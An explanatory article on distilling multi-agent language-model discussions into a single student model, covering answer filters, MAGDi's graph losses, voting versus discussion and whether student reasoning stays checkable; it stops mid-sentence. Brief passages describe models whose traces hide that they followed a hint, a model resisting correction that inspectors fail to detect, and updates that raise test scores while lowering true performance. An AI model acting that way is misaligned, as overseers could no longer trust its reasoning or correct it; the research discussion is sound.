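# Distilling multi-agent reasoning into small language models, and whether the student's reasoning can still be checked

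## What multi-agent distillation is, and what it means for reasoning to be verifiable

Multi-agent distillation means training one small language model (the student) on what a group of language models (the teacher) produced, so that the student can afterwards answer alone. The aim is to save computation. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and every token takes computing time. Three models that each answer a question twice use about six times the computation of one model that answers once, and more if they also have to read each other's answers. MAGDi, a 2024 method for training a student on recorded discussions, was designed to avoid repeating that computation for every question.

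When a group of models works in writing, a reader can use the transcript to see which model proposed what, which objection led to a change, and whether any disagreement remained at the end. The student writes a single text. That text may give the reader less to check even if the student matches the group's accuracy, or it may look just as checkable when it is not. The outcome depends a good deal on what the student is trained to copy.

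### Distillation

Distillation is older than today's language models. Averaging the predictions of many networks improves accuracy, but running them all for every user takes a lot of computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) therefore trained one small network to reproduce the probabilities that a large network, or the average of several, gives to every possible answer. Even the probabilities of wrong answers are informative. In their example, a network shown a BMW will rarely label it a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to label it a carrot.

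A network computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for each possible answer i, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

qᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher T flattens the distribution, so that the small probabilities of wrong answers become large enough to influence training. Write pᵢ(T) for the teacher's probabilities, qᵢ(T) for the student's at the same temperature, and y for the correct answer. The quantity that training minimises, the loss, is then

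L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ(T) log qᵢ(T) − λ log q_y(1)

The first term trains the student to match the teacher's whole distribution, and the second trains it to predict the correct label. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small weight λ on the second term. The gradients of the first term shrink as 1/T², so without the factor T², changing the temperature would also change the balance between the terms. In their speech recognition experiment, a single network classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks raised this to 61.1%, and one network distilled from the ten reached 60.8%. The student therefore learned from several teachers, but the teachers never communicated with each other.

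For a language model, the same loss applies at every token, with the whole vocabulary as the possible answers, but computing it requires the teacher's probabilities. Owners of proprietary models often do not release these, and different model families split text into different tokens, so their probabilities cannot be compared directly (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, 2026). The usual alternative comes from Kim and Rush's work on machine translation, *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). The teacher writes an answer for each training input, and the student learns to predict that text token by token, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The student can learn only what is in the text. If the teacher gave two answers similar probabilities and wrote down one, the student gets no information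 about the other.

Training on someone else's text has another weakness. A student that answers alone continues from its own words, and an early slip can take it somewhere the teacher's texts never went. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the problem to earlier work on imitation learning: a small error rate ε at each step can, in the worst case, add a cost of order εn² over n steps. On-policy distillation is the remedy that Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, proposed for language models. The student writes an answer, and the teacher's probabilities serve to score that answer token by token. For a question x and a student-written answer y, the loss is

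L = average over positions n of D( teacher's next-token probabilities after x and y₁…yₙ₋₁ ‖ student's next-token probabilities after the same text )

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares fine-tuning on teacher text to watching a grandmaster play, reinforcement learning to being told only who won, and on-policy distillation to having each of one's own moves graded. The method is also cheap. In figures that Thinking Machines Lab quotes from the developers of the Qwen3 models, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on a competition mathematics test with 1,800 hours of processor time, against 67.6% with 17,920 hours for reinforcement learning.

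The grade measures how closely the student resembles the teacher, though, not whether its answer is right. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, when the right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt. The scores penalised the tokens that began the student's errors but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it. Song and Zheng add that even a capable teacher's probabilities can mislead when the teacher continues from a student's mistake.

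### Chain-of-thought distillation and the answer filter

Language models do better on many problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call this writing a chain of thought, or a trace. Chain-of-thought distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's traces as well as its answers. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, gave an early version: prompt a very large model to think step by step, throw away the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and fine-tune a small model on the rest. In the notation of Kajitsuka and colleagues, the teacher writes a trace r and an answer ŷ for a question x whose correct answer is y. The training set and loss are

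D = { (x, r, ŷ) : ŷ = y }

L = −Σ log P_student(r, ŷ | x), summed over D

The answer filter is the condition ŷ = y. It does not include the trace r, even though r supplies nearly all the tokens the student learns to write.

Ho and colleagues read the traces by hand for one dataset, multiple-choice questions about dates, and found that 28% of those with a correct answer contained incorrect reasoning. Students trained only on hand-picked sound traces did 5 to 11% worse than students trained on every trace with a correct answer, because hand-picking left fewer examples. With equal numbers of examples, the students trained on hand-picked traces did 5 to 8% better. This is one teacher and one dataset, but it suggests why filtering by answer alone has lasted, since someone who cares only about accuracy may do better to keep the flawed traces.

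*STaR* (2022), which also used the filter early on, described removing bad reasoning as an open problem for questions with few possible answers, where a guess is often correct. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) adds a second stage, in which a separate model judges the steps of the traces that pass. *Hint Tuning* (2026) argues that the filter also discards useful reasoning. Only 421 of its 1,000 collected traces had correct answers, and the filter removed mainly long attempts at hard problems, which contained the most exploration and self-correction. The paper reports that training on all 1,000 traces worked better, although that set was also more than twice as large.

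Distillation also does not always raise accuracy. When Kajitsuka and colleagues compared students before and after distillation on five mathematics benchmarks, most had got worse. Most improved on reasoning tasks chosen because the students lagged far behind the teachers. Each student had a single teacher.

### Three kinds of teacher

The simplest group consists of models that answer independently, like the ten speech networks. Self-consistency, which samples one language model many times and takes the most frequent answer, also belongs here. Such a group leaves behind separate traces and a vote count.

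Models can also discuss a question with each other. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) established the usual procedure. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' full answers, with an instruction to use them as additional information and update its own answer. This exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Most papers call this "debate", but *MADA-RL* (2026) distinguishes it from an older use of the word, in which opponents argue before a judge. The term "discussion" avoids the confusion.

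One of their examples asks for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 by trial and error, and the other correctly answered 595. After reading the other's solution, the first agent adopted the correct number of rubies but still miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After another exchange, it wrote that it agreed with 595. An answer filter would keep that last reply because its answer is correct, even though it repeats the other agent's figures and contains no calculation of the emeralds.

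Du and colleagues had three agents, all using a version of GPT-3.5, discuss problems over two rounds. Accuracy on arithmetic expressions rose from 67.0% for one agent to 81.8%, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. On school word problems, accuracy was 77.0% for one agent, 81.0% for the vote and 85.0% for discussion. Each test had only a hundred problems, and on the word problems the margin over voting is within the reported error. Later results are less favorable to discussion. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that voting over the agents' first answers accounts for most of the gains. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), after more than 5,500 runs with small models, found that essentially all of the benefit comes with the first exchange. The two findings differ on how much discussion helps, but both suggest that long discussions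 add little accuracy.

Du and colleagues did not train a student. In answer to the objection that discussion takes more computation, they suggested that discussions could serve as data that "may be distilled back to self-improve the original base model". The same model would then be both teacher and student, and only later work introduced a smaller student. On-policy training can also use discussion. In *MAD-OPD* (2026), two teachers answer separately, read both answers and revise their own before they guide the student.

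The third arrangement is a pipeline of specialised roles. In the simplest form that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, a planner writes a plan, and an executor receives it and answers the question. Because the models divide the work, there may be no second answer to compare, but the record can still be detailed. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (a 2026 preprint dated 2027), Luo, Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that makes too broad a change, sees a test fail, undoes the change, makes a narrower one and tests again. They describe two steps before transfer: selection, which removes incidental material, and abstraction, which separates the general strategy from the details of that program.

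Whether a group of agents leaves a record of its reasoning depends on its instructions. Some prompts in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tell the debaters to think in private and output only the final answer. A student model could not learn from such a transcript how the debaters reached their answer.

### Five meanings of "verifiable"

"Verifiable reasoning" may mean that someone can check the answer independently. A test suite can run a program, a proof checker can examine a formal proof, and anyone can recompute a sum. Whether such a check is possible depends on the task, not the training method. The check is also weaker when there are few possible answers, since random guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time.

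People who call reasoning verifiable may mean that each step is true and follows from the ones before. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted right answers with unsound reasoning into six types. One is numerical coincidence, where invalid working happens to give the right number, as when someone cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. Another is the "miracle step" of the title, a correct result that appears suddenly with no derivation. Strong models also give right answers with unsound reasoning. On a set of 32 questions, this was true of 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. A smaller model's right answers to these questions had all been unsound, so ordinary rates should be lower. These models were not students in a distillation experiment.

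Faithfulness is a different property. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that are part of the model's computation from traces that rationalise an answer after the fact. In research reviewed by *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models given a question that contains a hint to the answer frequently follow the hint without mentioning it in the trace. A reader cannot detect this from the trace alone. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* for evaluating both the faithfulness of traces and the validity of their steps, because the accuracy of final answers does little to show what went wrong.

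A group of agents also produces a record of who objected and what changed. In *Overtaught, Underlearned*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) label each correct solution by its history. A solution is initial if it comes from the first round, sustained if the same agent was also right in the round before, corrected if the agent had been wrong in every earlier round, and recovered if the agent had earlier been right and then gone wrong. The paper also counts how many of the other agents were right in the previous round. Two identically worded solutions can therefore have different histories.

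Finally, confidence can be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error is a common measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy. A group of agents can also use disagreement among its members as a sign of uncertainty, which a single member can't do. Du and colleagues found this sign more reliable than asking agents directly how sure they were, because the agents reported high confidence even on facts about which they contradicted one another.

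Apart from the outside check, a student can lose any of these properties and keep the others. If it recalls an answer and then writes a textbook derivation for it, the steps are correct but the trace is unfaithful. A student that adds where it should multiply, and writes that down, produces a faithful trace with a wrong step. Either student might be well or badly calibrated, and either may leave out an objection that a teacher raised.

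### Three boxes of pens

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, discuss how many good pens are in 3 boxes of 12 if 5 pens are faulty. The answer is 36 − 5 = 31. A and C keep their first answers, and B changes its answer after reading A's.

| Text | Reasoning | Answer | Answer filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 5 = 31 | 31 | keeps |
| Agent B, first attempt | 3 + 12 − 5 = 10 | 10 | discards |
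| Agent B, after reading A | Each box holds 12, so multiply: 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 5 = 31 | 31 | keeps |
| Agent C | 3 × 12 = 35; 4 are faulty; 35 − 4 = 31 | 31 | keeps |

C made two mistakes, one in the multiplication and one in copying the number of faulty pens, but they cancel out. The filter keeps the text because C's final answer, 31, matches the correct one. Zhou and colleagues also base their labels on the final answer, so B's second attempt would count as a correction made with two correct peers, including C.

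The student now trains on three examples, each consisting of the question followed by one agent's text. The loss rewards "3 × 12 = 35" in C's text exactly as it rewards "3 × 12 = 36" in the other two. The examples leave out B's first attempt. They also don't show that B had seen A's solution when it wrote its second attempt, because the student's input is only the question. B's text therefore reads as if B solved the problem correctly on its first try. If B had written "I agree with Agent A" instead, the student would be learning to cite an agent that is absent from its input.

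The filtered examples also omit the group's doubt. In the first round, two of the three agents answered 31 and one answered 10. A student trained on the average of those answers, as in Hinton and colleagues' method, would have had a target probability of one third for 10, but all three filtered examples give 31. Even a two-thirds probability for 31 would have overstated how well the group had reasoned, since only A had a sound derivation at that point.

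A second filter that checks the steps would remove C's text, but it would not restore B's mistake or the exchange that corrected it. Restoring those requires training on the discarded answer, either as an example of what not to write or as part of a longer text in which the student makes the error and then corrects it.

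## Theory: when one model can stand in for several

One model can do the work of some groups of agents by taking on their roles in turn, but other groups work only because their members are separate. A designer can often tell which kind a group is before training a student, and the difference affects what there is for the student to learn.

### Rewriting a group as one agent

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, converts groups of agents into a single agent with a library of skills. A skill consists of a short description, which the model uses to decide when the skill applies, and instructions for carrying it out. A pipeline with a planner, a solver and a checker becomes one model whose prompt lists a planning skill, a solving skill and a checking skill. Li calls the conversion compilation. A group M is compilable if there is a single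 agent S such that, for every input x and every output y,

P_M(y | x) = P_S(y | x)

This definition requires the single agent to give every answer, including every wrong one, exactly as often as the group does. Two systems that are both right 90% of the time don't meet it if they make different mistakes.

Li states, without a proof, that a group is compilable if and only if it meets three conditions. One is that the agents' messages fit into a single sequence without losing information. A single model has to write everything in order, with its earlier text in view. Pipelines meet this condition, as do a writer and a critic who take turns, because each agent waits for the previous one. Majority voting does not, because the agents have to answer independently. Suppose three agents answer independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. At least two of them will be right with probability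 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. If one model instead writes three answers in a row, and the second and third repeat the first, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

The agents must also share their whole history. In some groups, a checker receives a question and a proposed answer without the working, so it has to solve the problem afresh. A single model that has just written the working still has it in its context, and telling the model to ignore it doesn't guarantee that it will. Replacing such a group with one model therefore removes the safeguard of an independent check.

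The remaining condition is that every agent runs on the same underlying model. If one agent runs on a model specially trained in chemistry, telling a general model to act as a chemist will not give it the missing knowledge. A discussion among models from different developers therefore fails this condition. Discussions among copies of one model, like those of Du and colleagues, meet this condition but fail another, because the copies write their first answers independently.

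These conditions describe a fixed model that follows written instructions. Distillation changes a model's weights, so the "only if" part doesn't apply to a distilled student. A student could learn some chemistry from the specialist's traces, or learn to give the answer that usually wins the vote, even though neither group is compilable. A compilable pipeline of large models may still be too difficult for a small student, since Li's single agent is as capable as the agents it replaces.

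Li's experiments compare accuracy, which can be similar even when output distributions differ, so they test something weaker than the definition. GPT-4o-mini played every role in three groups of agents, then did the same work in a single call with 54% fewer tokens on average. Accuracy went from 94% to 92% on school word problems and from 84% to 88% on questions that require combining several facts. It stayed at 100% on programming problems, but that score only recorded whether the code was syntactically valid. Even if the final answers had equal distributions, the single agent's written steps might be less sound than the group's.

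A prompt can also hold only a limited number of roles. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked the right skill more than 90% of the time when given up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time when given 200. Similarity between skills caused much of the error, and with 20 clearly distinct skills the models made no mistakes. This limit applies to prompting more than to distillation, because a student that has learned one way of working doesn't choose from a written list of skills.

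### What discussion adds beyond a vote

Independent sampling fails Li's conditions, and it may also give groups most of their advantage. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks and compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote taken after two, three or five rounds of discussion. They tried three kinds of discussion, in which every agent read all the others, each agent read only some of them, or a central agent combined the answers. The table gives average accuracy, and its last two columns use the kind of discussion that did best for each model.

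| Model | One agent | Vote, no discussion | Two rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 67.5% |

Discussion beat voting on some benchmarks. On commonsense questions, Qwen reached 85.7% after two rounds of discussion, compared with 83.0% for voting. But on arithmetic, voting reached 99%, compared with 76% for the same kind of discussion. Du and colleagues found the opposite on arithmetic, using a different model and three agents instead of five. It is hard to tell from these two papers alone which difference matters.

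Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of an agent. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and it chooses an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. Suppose there are K possible answers, and the correct one is ahead of its nearest rival by a margin Δ in probability. If the number of agents N is larger than K/Δ², then

P(the vote is correct) ≥ 1 − exp( −N (Δ/√K − 1/√N)² )

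If each agent chooses among four options, with a 40% chance of picking the correct answer and a 20% chance of picking the runner-up, the guarantee applies only above 100 agents. The vote is then correct with a probability of at least 63% with 400 agents and more than 99.9% with 1,600. Voting can therefore turn a small advantage into near certainty, even when each agent is usually wrong. The formula gives no guarantee for five agents, but the paper's appendix gives a sharper result for small groups.

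Discussion has no such effect in the model. When an agent reads the others' answers, it adds one unit of weight to an answer each time that answer appears. Let A be the agent's total weight, p the share on the correct answer and n the number of answers it reads. If the agents whose answers it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, it expects to read np correct answers, so

expected new share = (pA + np) / (A + n) = p

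Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, a martingale. In a given discussion, some agents still correct a mistake and others abandon a right answer, but on average these changes cancel out. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round.

The obvious objection is that these agents count answers and ignore reasons. In the pens example, agent C's 31, which rests on two errors, would carry as much weight as agent A's sound derivation. If good arguments persuaded agents more often than bad ones, the expected share would rise. The flat accuracy suggests that good arguments had little such advantage with the models Choi and colleagues tested, but it doesn't show that this is true of discussion in general.

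To measure how much discussion could improve, they also tested a variant in which agents kept a correct answer once they had given it. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%, but it requires knowing the correct answer in advance. Two practical variants used the previous round's majority as a guide and reached 75% and 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did about equally well with discussion or voting. When the agents had different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, discussion beat voting on medical questions by 84.2% to 82.4%. All of these agents ran on the same underlying model, so the experiments don't show what happens when one model has information that another lacks.

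If voting supplies most of the gain, discussion transcripts can improve a student's accuracy less than their length suggests. Voting gives a better guess at the answer, which helps training when the correct answer is unknown. Filtering traces by their final answers already requires knowing the correct ones, so in that case the group mainly contributes more traces and more variety. Independent samples could supply much of that variety, and later training experiments suggest that small students stop benefiting as teachers are added.

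In principle, a student trained on the winning answers could learn to give them directly and so get the benefit of voting. Its answers would then not show that the teacher had been divided. Averaging several teachers' predictions also loses information about who disagreed. Choi and colleagues measured only accuracy, not whether the exchange helps a reader check the reasoning.

### Iterated amplification

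The idea of training one model to replace a group is older than most work on language-model discussions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train models on tasks too large for one person to perform or judge, such as designing a transit system. In this method, called iterated amplification, a person H splits a question into subquestions, several copies of a model X answer them, and H combines the results. X then learns to predict the group's final answer from the question alone. As X improves, so do the group's answers, which become X's next training targets. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate H's choices.

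One of their test problems concerns a permutation, a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position. The question is where an item ends up after, say, 16 applications of the rule. H asks where the item is after 8 applications, then where an item starting from that position would be after 8 more. The group can answer for 16 as soon as X can answer for 8. X then learns to answer for 16 directly, which allows the group to answer for 32.

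Christiano and colleagues tried five problems of this sort, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. The algorithm had to demonstrate between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per problem, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. On the permutation problem, X was always less accurate than the group it imitated. These are toy problems with known decompositions, and the paper does not show that people can split realistic tasks the same way.

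The training examples for X contain questions and final answers but no subquestions. Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that X will generally not follow the same structure. They consider this an advantage because solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving it in pieces. It also makes the work harder to check. An overseer can examine both halves of the group's 16-step calculation but gets only one answer from X. Asking X the two 8-step questions separately would test whether its answers are consistent, but would not reveal how it reached its original answer.

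Wei Dai raised this difficulty with Christiano in 2018, in the comments on Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. Christiano had suggested that amplification could produce a comprehensible model of the world, since people would supply the reasoning that made it work. Dai asked how the model would stay comprehensible after distillation. Christiano answered that the group would represent its knowledge as large trees of messages, which training would compress and a supervisor could unpack to check the model's work. This design is possible, but the 2018 experiments did not include it, and their X produced only an answer, with nothing to unpack.

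Dai's post also argues that splitting work into small, checkable pieces can make some abilities unusable. A translator applies knowledge of a language to whole sentences and can't put much of it into words, so a group whose members see only fragments can't use it. Christiano accepted that amplification would lose some abilities in this way, and hoped the system could regain them by learning from outside sources.

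Another response is to have the group inspect each new model. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes a version in which a person, helped by an earlier model, looks for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever the training target changes. This overseer is always at least as strong as the group that the new model imitates. But the new model may become stronger than its target by compressing what the group does, and Hubinger thinks it must compress a great deal for the method to be competitive. The new model may also be too opaque to inspect successfully. The Arbital wiki entry *Informed oversight* makes the related point that a smarter overseer can still struggle to judge a weaker agent's work. Hubinger suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule out deception, or making the overseer's assessment part of the training loss.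 Both depend on tools for examining a model's internal workings. Christiano himself, in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), listed failure to detect a model that resists correction as one way amplification might fail.

Automating the inspection creates another problem when the cycle repeats, because a model can pass the same test after every round and still gradually get worse. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that every update in a series can raise a model's score on a limited test while lowering its true performance. Their result concerns updates in general and involves no distillation experiment.

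Students in chain-of-thought distillation, unlike X, do give an overseer written steps to read, though those steps may be unfaithful.

### Which parts of a workflow to keep

Iterated amplification discards the group's whole way of working. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, ask whether some parts are worth keeping. They turn data science workflows into written skills for a single agent that can use tools. Like Li, they do not train a smaller model's weights. They separate capability resources (tools and factual knowledge) from pipeline guidance (rules about the order of steps and when to choose one method over another). Resources give an agent more options, and guidance steers it towards some of them.

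The difference matters in causal estimation, where the agent has to estimate from data how much one thing affects another. Xu and colleagues gave an agent the same tools and knowledge with and without the guidance. On the same tasks, the guidance improved the score for choosing the right statistical method by 19.6 points but worsened the score for the estimate's numerical error by 10.3 points. Both scores are normalised against an unaided agent. The first is the share of the possible improvement over that agent that the skill achieves, and the second is the share of that agent's error that the skill removes.

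A likely reason is that the guidance directs the agent towards a particular method. This helps when the method is graded. When only the resulting number is graded, several methods may come close, and strict guidance can keep the agent from using a better one.

Xu and colleagues propose a measure, Behavior-Outcome Freedom or F, to predict which case applies before anyone writes the skill. The unaided agent attempts the same question several times. For every pair of attempts, one records how differently the agent behaved and how far apart the scores were. F is then

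F = 1 − ρ

where ρ is the rank correlation between the behaviour differences and the score gaps. Suppose there are three attempts, A, B and C, and two ways of scoring them:

| Pair | Difference in behaviour | Score gap, first scoring | Score gap, second scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

Under the first scoring, the more differently the agent behaved, the further apart the scores were. The correlation is 1 and F is 0, so steering the agent towards a successful approach should help. Under the second scoring, the order is exactly reversed, so the correlation is −1 and F is 2. Similar behaviour goes with very different scores, which makes copying a successful approach unreliable. An F near 1 means that behaviour and score have little consistent relation.

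For the causal estimation tasks, F was about 0.55 when the score was method choice and 0.85 when it was numerical error. Across 16 comparisons, the benefit of the guidance fell as F rose, with a correlation of −0.80. Xu and colleagues' conversion procedure, AdaSkill, therefore keeps the guidance only when F is low enough, but always keeps the tools and knowledge that pass its checks. F alone does not predict the benefit, which also depends on whether the guidance points towards good solutions, so they apply F only to workflows that already perform well on the task.

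When pipeline guidance makes an analysis follow fixed stages, a reviewer can check the data, the choice of method and the calculation in turn. Neither task scores nor F measures this benefit, so a designer who needs reviewable work may have reason to keep the guidance even where it makes the estimates less accurate.

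## Training students on recorded discussions

Plain fine-tuning on the correct solutions from a discussion leaves out the mistakes and the record of which model had read what. *MAGDI* (Chen, Saha and colleagues, 2024) proposed storing the whole discussion as a graph and training the student on every part of it. Two later methods, SMAGDi and FAR, build on MAGDI. FAR uses the same recorded discussions, so its training method can be compared with MAGDI's while the teachers stay fixed.

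*Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (2025) also builds graphs from recorded discussions, but trains on preferences between responses. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds rewards for individual steps. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) splits each discussion into short training records and labels each record with the source of its information.

### From a discussion to a graph

The discussions follow the procedure of *ReConcile* (2023), an earlier method by three of the same researchers. In MAGDi, GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 each write an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the answers differ, each model receives all three responses and responds again. Its prompt also includes a few solved questions with human explanations, chosen because those explanations had led one of the other models to correct a mistake. The discussion ends when all three agree or after three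 rounds, and a vote weighted by confidence decides the group's answer.

In the graph, a node is one model's response in one round. An edge connects an earlier response to a later one if the model that wrote the later one had read the earlier one. Immediate agreement gives three nodes and no edges. One round of discussion gives six nodes and nine edges, and three rounds give twelve nodes and 27 edges. Each node is labelled correct or incorrect based only on its final answer. The discussion about boxes of pens would give six nodes, five of them labelled correct. Two of those five would be agent C's, which reach the correct answer because its errors cancel out.

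Chen and colleagues built 1,000 graphs for each of five benchmarks: StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts), CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). In about half of the 5,000 graphs, the models agreed immediately, so there was no discussion to learn from. This happened for 215 of the 1,000 MATH questions and 736 of the 1,000 ARC-Challenge questions. Judging by counts from Zhou and colleagues, about one in ten of these unanimous responses was wrong on StrategyQA.

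### Three losses

MAGDi trains the student with one loss for correct responses, one for incorrect responses and one for the edges. Let q be the question, V⁺ the set of correct responses and V⁻ the set of incorrect ones. The loss for correct responses is the same as in chain-of-thought distillation:

L⁺ = −Σ log p_student(x | q), summed over every response x in V⁺

To use the incorrect responses, MAGDi adds a small layer that turns the student's internal representation of a response into a score s between −1 and 1. It then compares each correct response x with each incorrect response z to the same question:

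L⁻ = Σ max(0, 1 − s(x) + s(z)), summed over the pairs

If the correct response scores 0.6 and the incorrect one 0.1, the loss is 0.5. If they score 0.8 and −0.3, the loss is zero, because the scores already differ by more than 1. In the pens example, agent C's solution and B's first attempt both contain errors (C's includes "3 × 12 = 35"), but this loss would push C's score above B's because only C's solution ends in the right number.

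The loss for the edges uses a graph neural network, a network that lets each node's representation depend on its neighbours. It starts with one vector per response, in a matrix h, and updates them all by

h_new = ReLU(D⁻¹ M h W)

Here M records which nodes have an edge between them, and also links each node to itself. D⁻¹ divides by the number of links, W holds weights that the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each response therefore gets a transformed average of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors. After two updates, a classifier predicts whether each response is correct:

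L_I = −Σ log(probability that the classifier gives to the true label), summed over all responses

The total loss is αL⁺ + βL⁻ + γL_I, with weights between 0 and 1. Only L⁺ trains the student to write responses. The other two train it to tell correct responses from incorrect ones, on the theory that better representations will also improve the responses it writes. After training, MAGDi discards the graph network, and the student answers from the question alone.

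There are two reasons to expect the extra losses to have a limited effect. First, in half of the graphs, the teachers agree at once. All three responses then have the same label, so L⁻ has no pairs to compare and the graph network has no edges to use. Second, in the equations, the starting vectors come from the student, but in the code that Chen and colleagues released, a separate script computes them before training. If they then stay fixed, L_I has less influence on the student's weights than the equations suggest.

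### How much the discussion contributes

To measure the value of each part, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on larger and larger portions of the graphs. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Training material | Accuracy | Added points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.17% | |
| GPT-4's correct responses | 52.27% | 6.10 |
| Level 1: all three teachers' correct responses before discussion | 53.77% | 1.50 |
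| Level 2: correct responses from later rounds as well | 54.81% | 1.04 |
| Level 3: incorrect responses as well | 55.47% | 0.66 |
| Level 4: edges as well (full MAGDi) | 56.88% | 1.41 |
| *The teacher group itself* | 79.16% | |

The student gained 10.71 points, and 57% of that came from GPT-4 alone. Levels 2 and 4, which add the later rounds and the edges, account for 2.45 points, or 23%. Level 3 is harder to classify because its incorrect responses come from both before and during the discussion. If all of Level 3 is counted as interaction, the share from interaction rises to 29%.

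Even 23% may be too high, because the later rounds also supply more text. On MATH, the graphs contain about 8,200 responses, of which only 3,000 came before discussion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 enlarges the training set, but they did not train a student on an equally large set of independent responses, so extra samples alone might account for the 1.04 points. Another of their experiments has the same problem. Removing the 209 longest discussions from the CommonsenseQA data lowered accuracy from 72.56% to 70.65%, but it also removed 38% of all the responses.

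Level 4 adds no text, so its 1.41 points need a different explanation. When Chen and colleagues ignored the direction of the edges, average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, so it hardly mattered which response came first. When they linked every response to every other, accuracy fell by 2.2 points, which they take as evidence that the real pattern of replies is useful. But accuracy could fall even if that pattern carried no useful information, because the averaging step in a fully linked graph gives every response the same vector, so the classifier can't separate correct responses from incorrect ones.

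Zhou and colleagues later repeated the comparison on the same graphs, without MATH. A Mistral student scored 68.67% after plain fine-tuning on all correct responses, which corresponds to Level 2, and 69.75% after MAGDi. A Qwen student with 4 billion parameters scored 63.03% and 63.69%. The incorrect responses and the edges together therefore added 1.1 and 0.7 points, compared with 2.1 points on the same four benchmarks in the original experiment. MAGDi also took more than twice as much processor time to train as plain fine-tuning.

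Zhou and colleagues also trained one student on all four benchmarks together and tested it on three unfamiliar ones. Plain fine-tuning beat MAGDi by 0.5 points for Mistral and 0.3 for Qwen. The original paper reported better results for MAGDi on unfamiliar benchmarks, such as 64.3% against 57.5% on one set of arithmetic problems, but it compared MAGDi with a student taught by GPT-4 alone. The two findings are consistent if the benefit comes from having several teachers and not from the graph.

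The teachers may have gained little from discussion. In *ReConcile*'s tests on 100 StrategyQA questions, with ChatGPT in place of GPT-4, the vote was right 74.3% of the time before discussion and 79.0% after two rounds. Without the human explanations in the prompts, the group reached only 74.5%, so nearly all of the improvement seems to have depended on those explanations. Variety among the models also mattered, as three copies of ChatGPT reached only 72.2%. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* similarly reports that, across 23 small models, a majority vote over nine independent samples did at least as well as three agents discussing for three rounds.

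### The student compared with its teachers

Chen and colleagues also argue that the group's advantage over a single model passes to the student unusually well. They report that moving from one teacher to several improved the student by 12.70%, while moving from GPT-4 to the group improved the teachers by only 5.79%. Each figure is an average of five percentages, one per benchmark, and each percentage divides the gain by the higher of the two scores. A small gain on a very low score therefore counts for a lot:

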